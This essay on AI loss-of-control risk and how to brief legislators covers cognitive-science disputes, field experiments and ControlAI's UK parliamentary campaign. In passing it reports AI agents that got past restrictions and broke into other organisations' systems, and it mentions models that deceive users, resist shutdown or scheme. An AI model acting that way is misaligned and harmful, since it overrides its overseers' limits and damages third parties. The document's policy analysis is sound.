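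All this is the work of a few interested people, and no published survey shows what other control theorists think. We don't know how many of them have read about the control problem, or whether those who have are more worried than AI researchers. LEAP groups its experts into computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and think-tank researchers, with no separate group for control theorists. AAAI asks in its report's chapter on robots whether progress requires "a new synthesis of AI and control theory", but doesn't answer.

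### What cognitive scientists dispute

Some cognitive scientists think the whole debate rests on a mistake about what AI is. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, makes the boldest version of this claim and offers a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by training it on data.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw examples of situations and of how people acceptably behave in them. The engineer has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that does at least slightly better than guessing. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of acceptable ones in situation *s*, the program must choose an acceptable behaviour with probability at least |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε. With 10 acceptable behaviours out of 1,000, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeded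 1.1% of the time could be good enough. The engineer's method for finding the program is also allowed to fail sometimes. They prove that the task is still intractable, which means that the time any method needs grows too fast to be practical as the situations become more complex. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists do, that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" that lead people to a distorted picture of their own minds. If the paper is right, politicians who worry about AGI have been misled by such systems.

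*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes the step from the theorem to AGI. The proof allows the examples to follow any distribution, including extremely difficult ones. But human behaviour is highly structured, and particular learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit that structure. A task that is intractable in general can still be manageable in the cases that matter. For example, computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every instance of satisfiability, but chip designers routinely solve instances with a million variables. To repair the proof, someone would need to define "human-like" precisely and then show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. I would add that language models already predict people's next words far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with applying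 the theorem to ordinary language, although van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, not performance at any one size.

The AI results of 2026 don't refute the theorem, since finding a proof about fluid flow isn't the same as thinking like a person. But they make the theorem much less relevant to the control problem, because none of the three conditions for loss of control requires a system to resemble a human mind. Calling a system a decoy is no reason to expect it to be harmless if it can solve a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for generations.

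Another sceptical tradition holds that intelligence needs a body. Its proponents argue that minds develop by acting on the world and seeing what happens, so a system that has only read about the world will lack common sense and a grasp of cause and effect. Of the 31% of respondents to AAAI's survey who chose to answer questions on embodiment, 75% thought it important for the future of AI research. Research mathematics is a poor test of this view because it doesn't require a body, but AI's results there show that a system can be extremely capable in some areas without one. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed that capability in some of those areas is dangerous.

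In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and three co-authors argue that it is a mistake to see AI models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, libraries and markets, which help people use what other people know. The comparison works quite well for a chatbot that summarises documents, but less well for an AI agent, which, unlike a library, can take actions such as breaking into another company's computers.

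Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, accepted in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that machines could be very intelligent but argued that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He said that evolution gave people a desire to dominate, and that engineers have no reason to build one into a machine. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligent machines will automatically want power. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires only that a machine has some goal and that power would help it reach that goal. OpenAI's agents apparently got past restrictions because the restrictions kept them from completing their tasks, and a desire to dominate isn't needed to explain that.

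Other cognitive scientists think their discipline has more to learn from AI than to teach it. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, which draws on a preprint co-written by Wilka Carvalho, stresses that what a system learns can depend heavily on the scale and richness of its experience. Psychologists often test their theories on simple laboratory tasks, and a learning method that looks hopeless on those tasks may do well with far more varied data. Some experimental evidence supports this optimism. Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks could not combine familiar concepts in new ways as people do, but in 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small network on a stream of such problems and found that it performed about as well as people. Hinton, whose first degree was in experimental psychology, also belongs to this tradition.

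The mathematical results of 2026 support this side's view of what trained networks can do. They are weaker evidence on whether the networks do it the way people do, which is what most cognitive scientists care about. They also don't settle whether people can keep such systems under control, since someone who expects AI to become extremely capable can still expect it to be obedient.

Nobody has published a survey of cognitive scientists on these questions. Sceptics and enthusiasts both write well and often, but that doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree with them. A legislator who invites one cognitive scientist to give evidence could hear that AGI is practically impossible or that it is close, and couldn't tell which view is more common.

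## Experiments on informing policymakers

Good advice may have no effect on a policymaker. Field experiments on informing policymakers can measure changes in attention, belief, and action. Attention, such as opening a link or coming to a meeting, is the easiest to measure. Belief is harder because someone has to ask policymakers what they think. Action, such as sponsoring a bill or adopting a policy, can take years to appear.

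### Attention: emails to state legislators

In late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff and an AI think tank emailed nearly all US state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether a story gets legislators' attention as well as expert information does. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Schiff and Schiff also worked on Jacobson's survey of state legislators.

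Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

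Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the control emails. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Legislators engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the economic ones, regardless of party.

Both figures are relative increases, and neither the abstract nor the researchers' public summary gives the baseline needed to convert them into absolute rates. If 3% of the control group engaged, a 34% increase means about 4%, or one more office per hundred. If 30% engaged, it means about 40%, or ten more. The first case is probably closer, since only 1.75% of legislators answered Jacobson's questionnaire, although clicking a link is much less work. Some of the increase may also have come from the linked material, because a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting than a think tank's home page.

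Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff call the first pattern a dilemma for anyone who wants to inform policymakers cheaply, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most but are less likely to respond. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparison between emails, because the differences between legislatures were not randomly assigned.

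The summary also describes stories as "just as persuasive as expert information", but clicks don't show whether anyone was persuaded. An aide might click on a link to see who is writing, then close the page. Somebody who registers for a webinar has shown interest in the subject, but may not attend, and may disagree with all of it if they do. A click is at best part of the first of the five steps of engagement, hearing of the problem.

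Clicks also don't measure which policies a legislator comes to favor. A legislator who reads about competition with China may conclude that American companies should build AI faster, which makes disaster more likely in Miller's model of a race. One who reads about Robert Williams may want tighter rules for the police. The two emails could get the same number of clicks but lead legislators to support unrelated laws. Neither email has much to do with loss of control, which is harder to illustrate with a true story because the worst cases have not happened.

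### Belief: an evening at Harvard

At a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, 89 of the roughly 180 people who came answered the same anonymous questions about their beliefs on AI before and after hearing the case for worrying. The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who was there to discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky about superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models will understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

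For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares adapted their main question, on the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Grace's survey of AI researchers, and added the assumption that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that increase partly reflects the format. People chose one of seven ranges, and the paper uses the midpoint of each, so the median could not fall between 50% and 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

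People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The pattern among everyone else is clearer, and it should encourage people who brief legislators, since many legislators are probably new to the subject. But one event with one main speaker can't show whether newcomers simply move towards whatever view they hear first. If they do, a good speaker on the other side might have moved the same people down, and the result might encourage opponents just as much.

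The experiment also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who clearly wanted them to. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. A comparison group that heard an equally long talk on another danger from AI would have shown how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Field made a similar comparison with AI researchers and found no clear difference.

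The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 93% already agreed with the extinction statement before the talk, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unimpressed. If none of those 40 raised their estimates, the share of respondents who did falls from 33% to 22%.

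People also became more confident, especially those who had known little beforehand. People whose estimates rose tended to become surer of them, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign of genuine changes in belief. But an audience swayed by a good speaker rather than by the arguments would show the same pattern. No question tested whether respondents understood the arguments better, and nobody surveyed them again a month later. The survey also didn't record whether respondents made policy, so it provides very little evidence of how a senator or an aide would react.

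### Action: mayors, voters and lobbyists

Experiments on other subjects have followed politicians for longer. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which holds a training convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. For the 2016 convention, the researchers randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 expected mayors to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. A local instructor explained the findings without jargon and handed out a short brief. The session drew 37.9% of the invited mayors.

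Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had received invitations, and reached an official in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and in effect divided the difference by the extra attendance that the invitations produced. They could not just compare mayors who attended with those who didn't, because younger and better-educated mayors were more likely to attend and might have been more likely to send letters anyway. A 10.3-point effect on those who attended is about 0.38 × 10.3, or 3.9 points, across all the invited mayors, which is roughly one extra municipality sending letters for every 26 invitations. The standard error of the 10.3-point estimate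 is 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 21 points. The session probably worked, but its effect could have been quite small.

The briefing also changed officials' beliefs. The instructor had told mayors that reminders raise tax compliance by about 12%. When interviewers later asked officials to estimate the effect, the control group was off by about 7 percentage points on average, and a mayor's attendance reduced that error by 1.4 points. Estimates also improved among tax officials, who had presumably heard about the research from the mayor or read the brief. So briefing one politician can inform the people who work for them, at least in a small administration.

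In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 municipal officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their earlier estimate towards the study's result, though about a quarter didn't move at all. The researchers found no sign that officials dismissed results that contradicted their views. But officials were poor at telling strong evidence from weak. In a simple statistical model, the weight a rational person gives a study, relative to their earlier opinion, rises in proportion to the study's sample size. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight. A minister who reads two surveys of AI experts could easily give too little weight to the larger one in the same way.

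Reminder letters were a favourable test, as Hjort and colleagues acknowledge. They are cheap, easy to send and hardly controversial, and about a third of municipalities already used them. A mayor can order them without asking a legislature. Rules for frontier developers, by contrast, are expensive for a powerful industry, and no single legislator can pass them. No trials have shown that any measure keeps a highly capable AI under control, so an instructor could not hand out a brief on such evidence.

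Before a special session of the New Mexico legislature in the summer of 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people on the governor's spending proposals (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

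The effect was concentrated among legislators from districts where support for the bill was low. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2015), a reanalysis, estimated that receiving the results cut these legislators' chance of voting for the bill by 37.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 67.5) and made almost no difference where support was high. Presumably many legislators had planned to vote for the bill and changed their minds when they learned that their voters disliked it. Across all districts, the estimated fall was 16 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

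Coppock had also concluded that legislators passed the information on to like-minded colleagues, which would have made the total effect nearly twice as large. He withdrew the claim in a correction to *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) after other researchers found a coding error. The experiment was too small to show whether the information spread, so campaigners can't cite New Mexico as evidence that a few well-briefed legislators will educate the rest.

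Professional lobbyists did worse. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four field experiments in which lobbyists, as part of their normal work, gave policy expertise to randomly chosen legislators on real bills that were important to their clients. The lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' public positions in any of the four. One possible reason is that the bills were already moving through the legislature, so many members may have made up their minds.

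Another possible explanation for all of these results is that politicians act on information mainly when it helps them get something they already want. The mayors wanted more tax revenue, and the New Mexico legislators presumably wanted to be re-elected. A lesson on instrumental convergence doesn't help a state senator with either goal. If this explanation is right, a poll of the senator's own district might do more for an AI bill than a lecture by a distinguished scientist. The poll would have to ask about the bill itself, as Butler and Nickerson asked about the governor's actual proposals, because voters who agree that reducing extinction risk is a priority may still oppose particular rules. A legislator who votes for a bill because it is popular may also be no better at judging whether it would work.

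### A trial on loss of control

None of these field experiments gave policymakers a message about loss of control, so the evidence on how they would respond to one is indirect. A direct trial would need a better comparison than the Harvard survey had. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding among 1,007 US adults, shows one way to design one. One group spent about six minutes using AI to write a personalised story in which they wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. A second group read a story that earlier researchers had used to encourage support for science, about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. This comparison helps to reveal whether people are just giving the answers they think the researchers want. A third group used the same AI tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, which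 shows the effect of the writing exercise by itself.

An experiment on loss of control could brief some legislative offices on the control problem and others on AI and fraud, with the same speaker and the same length of briefing. Attendance would measure attention. A few weeks later, researchers could test understanding with factual questions and ask legislators how likely they thought a loss of control was. The public record of bills, votes and questions at hearings would be a better measure of action than interviews, because legislators may tell interviewers what they want to hear. Researchers would need to decide in advance which bills count as reducing the risk, because otherwise they could count a bill to speed up AI development as a success.

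The biggest obstacle is the small number of legislators. Suppose that 5% of state legislators would sponsor a bill on frontier AI in a given session without a briefing, that a briefing doubles this to 10% among those who attend, and that 38% of those invited attend, as in Brazil. The rate among all those invited would then be about 6.9%. A trial would need about 4,900 legislators to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of significance. If the briefing raises the rate only to 7% among those who attend, the trial would need about 28,000, nearly four times as many state legislators as the United States has.

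A trial could therefore miss an effect large enough to matter, since one additional sponsor on the right committee might decide whether a bill gets a hearing. It would be more likely to detect changes in understanding or belief, which are probably larger, if enough offices answered the questions. A trial couldn't detect even those changes among the heads of frontier developers, because there are too few of them to divide into groups.

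## Reports from people who brief legislators

People who explain AI to legislators in person hear their questions firsthand, so they can report what confuses them. Field experiments that count how many legislators open an email don't measure this. The most detailed accounts of such meetings come from campaigners, who chose whom to approach, kept their own records and hoped for a particular result.

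### Congressional staff in 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the 50 to 70 meetings about AI that Orpheus, a pseudonymous researcher, had with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus was working for the Center for AI Safety, which released its statement on the risk of extinction from AI partway through the trip. Few of the AI governance people Orpheus consulted beforehand had ever spoken to a congressional aide, and one fairly prominent figure asked Orpheus not to go.

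Orpheus got meetings easily by sending a short mass email to aides who worked on technology. AI was fashionable at the time, and few offices had anyone who understood it. Those who replied were mostly fairly junior. They asked what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced AI. Most had no firm opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction, though Orpheus had expected them to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Some volunteered that they already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

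Aides who were worried rarely planned to act. Many were glad somebody else was thinking about the problem, but didn't intend to work on it and didn't expect their member of Congress to either. About 10% of offices were considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus could think of only about four aides who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance legislation. Orpheus believed that finding such allies was probably most of what the trip achieved.

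The meetings are weaker evidence about the control problem than they first appear. Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of dangers, so an aide who seemed receptive may have been thinking about cyberattacks. Being pleasant to visitors is also part of an aide's job. Orpheus and hath therefore give more weight to actions that took some effort, such as sharing a draft or introducing a colleague. Only a minority of aides did anything like this, though a few arranged introductions to a total of two members of Congress.

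Many aides asked for draft legislation, but Orpheus had only a paper of more than 20 pages to give them. In a later review of the trip, Orpheus said that telling officials AI matters for national security was no longer very useful, because most of them accepted it. The US government usually responds to a dangerous new technology by trying to develop it before its adversaries do. That makes sense if the main danger is that China develops advanced AI first, but not if nobody can control the AI that the winner builds.

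### What British parliamentarians knew

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, has briefed legislators far more systematically. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez met over 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had typically used ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more about AI.

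García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers twice as many meetings. It includes 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The 80 to 85% figure is an experienced observer's impression. García Martínez didn't test anyone, and the people who agreed to see her were not a random sample. It isn't obvious which way this biases the estimate. She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, who presumably knew more than their colleagues, but an MP who already understands AI has little reason to spend 45 minutes on the basics. Her sample works out at about 59 MPs' offices, so around nine in ten MPs had not had one of these briefings.

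She blames lack of time more than lack of interest. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no dedicated staff at all. Almost nobody in these offices can spend a week reading about AI. Parliamentarians told her they welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", and several said their usual visitors were technology companies promoting AI's benefits.

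Some of their misunderstandings were about the basics of AI. British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. García Martínez quotes an American campaigner who found similar ignorance in 2025. The campaigner met a member of Congress who didn't know that language models are hard to interpret, and an office director who needed help explaining what a data centre is.

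Others assumed that an AI must be conscious or evil in order to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. García Martínez replies that a system only needs to work out, correctly, that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its long-term goals. A chess program sacrifices a piece to set a trap without malice. This misconception matters because a legislator who thinks machines can't be conscious may conclude that loss of control is impossible, and no test result would change their mind.

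One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from developing a system with unacceptable risks, saying, "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez asked in reply whether boards always work perfectly. Directors can't stop a danger they don't recognise, and most of the boards in Deloitte's survey knew little about AI. Even a well-informed board may decide that holding back would only let a competitor build the same system.

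Two other obstacles were more a matter of attitude. Some people understood the argument but couldn't believe that anything so unimpressive might become dangerous. One aide said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The AI results of 2026 have presumably made that reaction rarer. Some parliamentarians instead thought that regulation was hopeless, since governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez answered that this was a reason to act before companies release a technology.

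### Why the names worked

García Martínez found that parliamentarians responded best to the list of people who had signed the extinction statement. When she opened by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, she could expect them to ask how, and she lacked the authority to convince them by herself. So she instead read out the statement and handed over the list, explaining who Hinton and Bengio were and pointing out the heads of the leading AI companies. Parliamentarians scanned the page, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates was on it, and were then ready to hear why the signatories were worried.

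Some of them objected that chief executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to warn the public. This reasonably answers the charge of hype, though people who sincerely believe a warning can still be wrong.

She used several other arguments once she had their attention. YouGov polls commissioned by ControlAI showed that 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft already have to do something similar. The phrase "grown, not built" helped people remember how training works, and newspaper cuttings were so popular that parliamentarians often asked to keep them. She wanted arguments that politicians could repeat to constituents, because politicians are reluctant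 to take a position they can't explain.

A busy non-specialist can reasonably rely on eminent people, but the list shows only that some experts are worried, not how many others disagree or how likely the worried experts think the danger is.

ControlAI could test its belief about names fairly easily by opening half its briefings, chosen at random, with the names of the signatories and the other half with an explanation of how training works. If 50% of people sign after hearing the names, 160 meetings would probably be enough to detect a drop to about 28% among those who heard the explanation instead. Without such a test, García Martínez's preference is based on her memory of conversations in which she was also improving the rest of her pitch.

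Once parliamentarians were worried, they wanted to know what to do. One interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, García Martínez started raising possible next steps earlier in the conversation. She noticed little difference between the parties, and thought that a background in computer science or an interest in other coordination problems mattered more. That is encouraging, but her request cost nobody any money. American state legislators also agreed across party lines that AI's risks were a major concern, but that agreement ended when somebody proposed a specific rule.

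### Counting the signatures

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks parliamentarians to support a statement of three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. The second praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the government to keep its promise to bring in binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

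Of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025, one in three had signed. The Effective Altruism Forum writer lgonza and a co-author later put the share at about 48.5%. They also report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026: 93 members of the Westminster parliament, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 members of the devolved legislatures.

These numbers are easy to misread, because they divide by different things:

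| Measure | Who is in the denominator | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|
| First sign-up rate, May 2025 | Lawmakers García Martínez had met | About 33% |
| Later sign-up rate, May 2026 | Politicians who attended a meeting and had not supported the campaign beforehand | About 48.5% |
| Share of the House of Commons, May 2026 | All 650 MPs | About 7% |

The later rate leaves out politicians who signed by email or just before their meeting began. That is the right choice for judging the briefings, since a meeting can't have persuaded someone who had already signed. Dividing the campaign's 125 signatures by its 160 or so meetings gives 78%, which overstates how many people said yes after a briefing. If all 160 meetings were with new people, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so signatories must have joined without a briefing to persuade them.

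lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. García Martínez thinks that the campaign began to spread by itself after 40 or 50 people had signed, as supporters introduced their colleagues and signing came to look less risky. If the 48.5% covers the whole campaign, people who had their first briefing after May 2025 must have signed at a rate of about 60%, unless some of the earlier ones signed late. That fits her story. It would also fit a better pitch, more alarming news or a change in who agreed to meet. Coppock withdrew his claim that legislators in New Mexico had passed information to one another, so the idea needs better evidence than a rising curve.

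Neither sign-up rate includes politicians who ignored ControlAI's emails or turned down a meeting. ControlAI has not published how many there were, and that number would be at least as informative as the share who signed. There is also no comparison group, and some of the people who signed after a briefing might have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the statement.

### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

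lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign, which collected 125 signatures, with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They emphasise that ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and had only about three people working on Parliament.

The authors disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The study ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

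Two of the eight campaigns recruited local councillors or voters and not parliamentarians, so they say little about speed in Parliament. A third, the anti-poverty charity Results UK, has drawn more than 375 parliamentarians into cross-party groups over 40 years. The other five make closer comparisons, and the ranking changes if we count only MPs:

| Campaign | What it asked MPs to do | MPs recruited | MPs per year |
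|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 in about a year | 87 |
| ControlAI | Sign the statement on AI | About 46 in 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 in 5.5 years | 35 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign letters against net-zero policies | About 50 in 3 years | 17 |
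| Conservative Environment Network | Join a group of Conservative MPs | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 9 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour but much more slowly than the top two campaigns. Its overall total looks better because nearly two-thirds of its signatories are peers or members of devolved legislatures. Averaging over many years also makes long campaigns look slow, because the most willing people tend to join first.

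ControlAI's campaigners can reasonably reply that the other campaigns had easier subjects. When the People's Pledge started, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI was raising a danger that many MPs had never thought about, using a word that made them uncomfortable. Keeping pace with Zero Hour is impressive for an unfamiliar cause. But the Big Ask also helped bring about a climate law, and the People's Pledge helped bring about a referendum, while ControlAI has no comparable result.

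### From signatures to Parliament

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on the threat from superintelligence, one of them about an international moratorium. Members repeatedly asked ministers what the government planned to do and whether it would consider a ban. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* takes credit for sparking both debates and for a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian parliament. According to lgonza and a co-author, one ControlAI staff member had met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months.

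These meetings plausibly helped, as the subject had been obscure in both parliaments and some of the people ControlAI briefed went on to raise it. The Canadian case suggests that the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the UK Parliament. However, legislators in both countries were also reading the same news, and García Martínez herself mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress as reasons for parliamentarians' growing interest.

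The campaign came closest to changing the law with new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's help and tabled it in March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Computer Weekly described the amendment as a "kill switch".

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains the full text of NC12, which would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system there, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to report the order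 to Parliament, with reasons, within seven days.

Its most practical provisions concerned preparation. The regulations would have had to require operators to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including the development of AI that can "escape human oversight".

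The clause addresses loss of control much more directly than the campaign statement, but would have been only a partial safeguard. A British minister can't switch off a data centre in Texas, and a shutdown power is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time. The clause also said that regulations "may" create the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have done nothing.

The Commons debated NC12 alongside many other amendments on 16 June 2026 but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote. All three lost, including a fairly mild request for a strategy on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. The bill then passed its final Commons stage without NC12.

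That outcome shows how little power backbenchers have when a government has a secure majority. ControlAI has concentrated on them, while technology companies have far better access to ministers. García Martínez replies that a problem has to become common knowledge before anybody can solve it, and the other campaigns give her some support. Friends of the Earth recruited 64% of MPs, and the climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began. But ControlAI had recruited only about 7% of MPs by May 2026, so it would need several times as many to exert that kind of pressure.

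Sobel tried again in September with a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, so the campaign had reached some people who know how to influence a government. The government still opposed the bill. On 30 November, Burnham himself warned that AI could develop more quickly than people can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). We can't confidently credit the briefings for his warning, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems in the meantime.

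### What a signature is worth

García Martínez treats a public stance as a sign that a legislator understands the issue and cares about it. Signing the campaign's statement requires less than that. Its first paragraph reports what other people have said, so a signatory could accept it while thinking those people are wrong. Like the extinction statement, it describes no mechanism, so a signature is poor evidence that a legislator understands the issue.

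Signing the statement does carry more weight than polite thanks at the end of a meeting. When ControlAI first showed it to MPs and aides, they all predicted that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". People who knew Parliament well evidently thought that signing would be embarrassing, so the first ten signatories took a real risk. But if García Martínez is right that each signature makes the next one easier, we also learn less from each one about the person who signed, since later signatories may be responding mainly to the names already there.

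Later behaviour is a better guide. More than 70 people at Westminster signed a letter in favour of a ban, which commits a politician to much more than asking for regulation does. Even if all of them had already signed the original statement, about 20 of its 93 Westminster signatories would not have signed the letter. Co-sponsoring an amendment takes still more effort, and only 11 MPs co-sponsored NC12.

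Orpheus similarly found dozens of sympathetic aides in Washington, but only about four who were useful. A newcomer persuaded in 45 minutes may be talked out of it just as quickly by an AI company's lobbyist. Nobody has published a follow-up on what the people ControlAI briefed still believed a year later.

### Whether talk of extinction misleads

Some critics would prefer that legislators not hear this message. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, argued that warnings about powerful future AI distract from harms that companies are already causing, such as worker exploitation and the spread of synthetic media. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that policies designed to stop superintelligence could make society less safe by concentrating AI in a few hands.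 On their view, ControlAI leaves the legislators it persuades worse informed.

Tests so far have given little support to the claim that attention to existential risk distracts from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that reading about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The participants were members of the public, though, and it is easier for a person to worry about two risks at once than for a parliament to debate both. There is also some evidence from the UK Parliament. Its human rights committee called for a broad AI law in September 2026, when fears of extinction were prominent in the news (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). García Martínez also found that deepfakes,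 a present harm, led some parliamentarians to take an interest in the larger danger.

MPs' offices have limited time, and ControlAI focuses on extinction risk from superintelligence. It declines to support policies that don't address that risk, including a moratorium on building data centres. An MP briefed on AI only by ControlAI will therefore hear little about other problems, such as biased hiring software.

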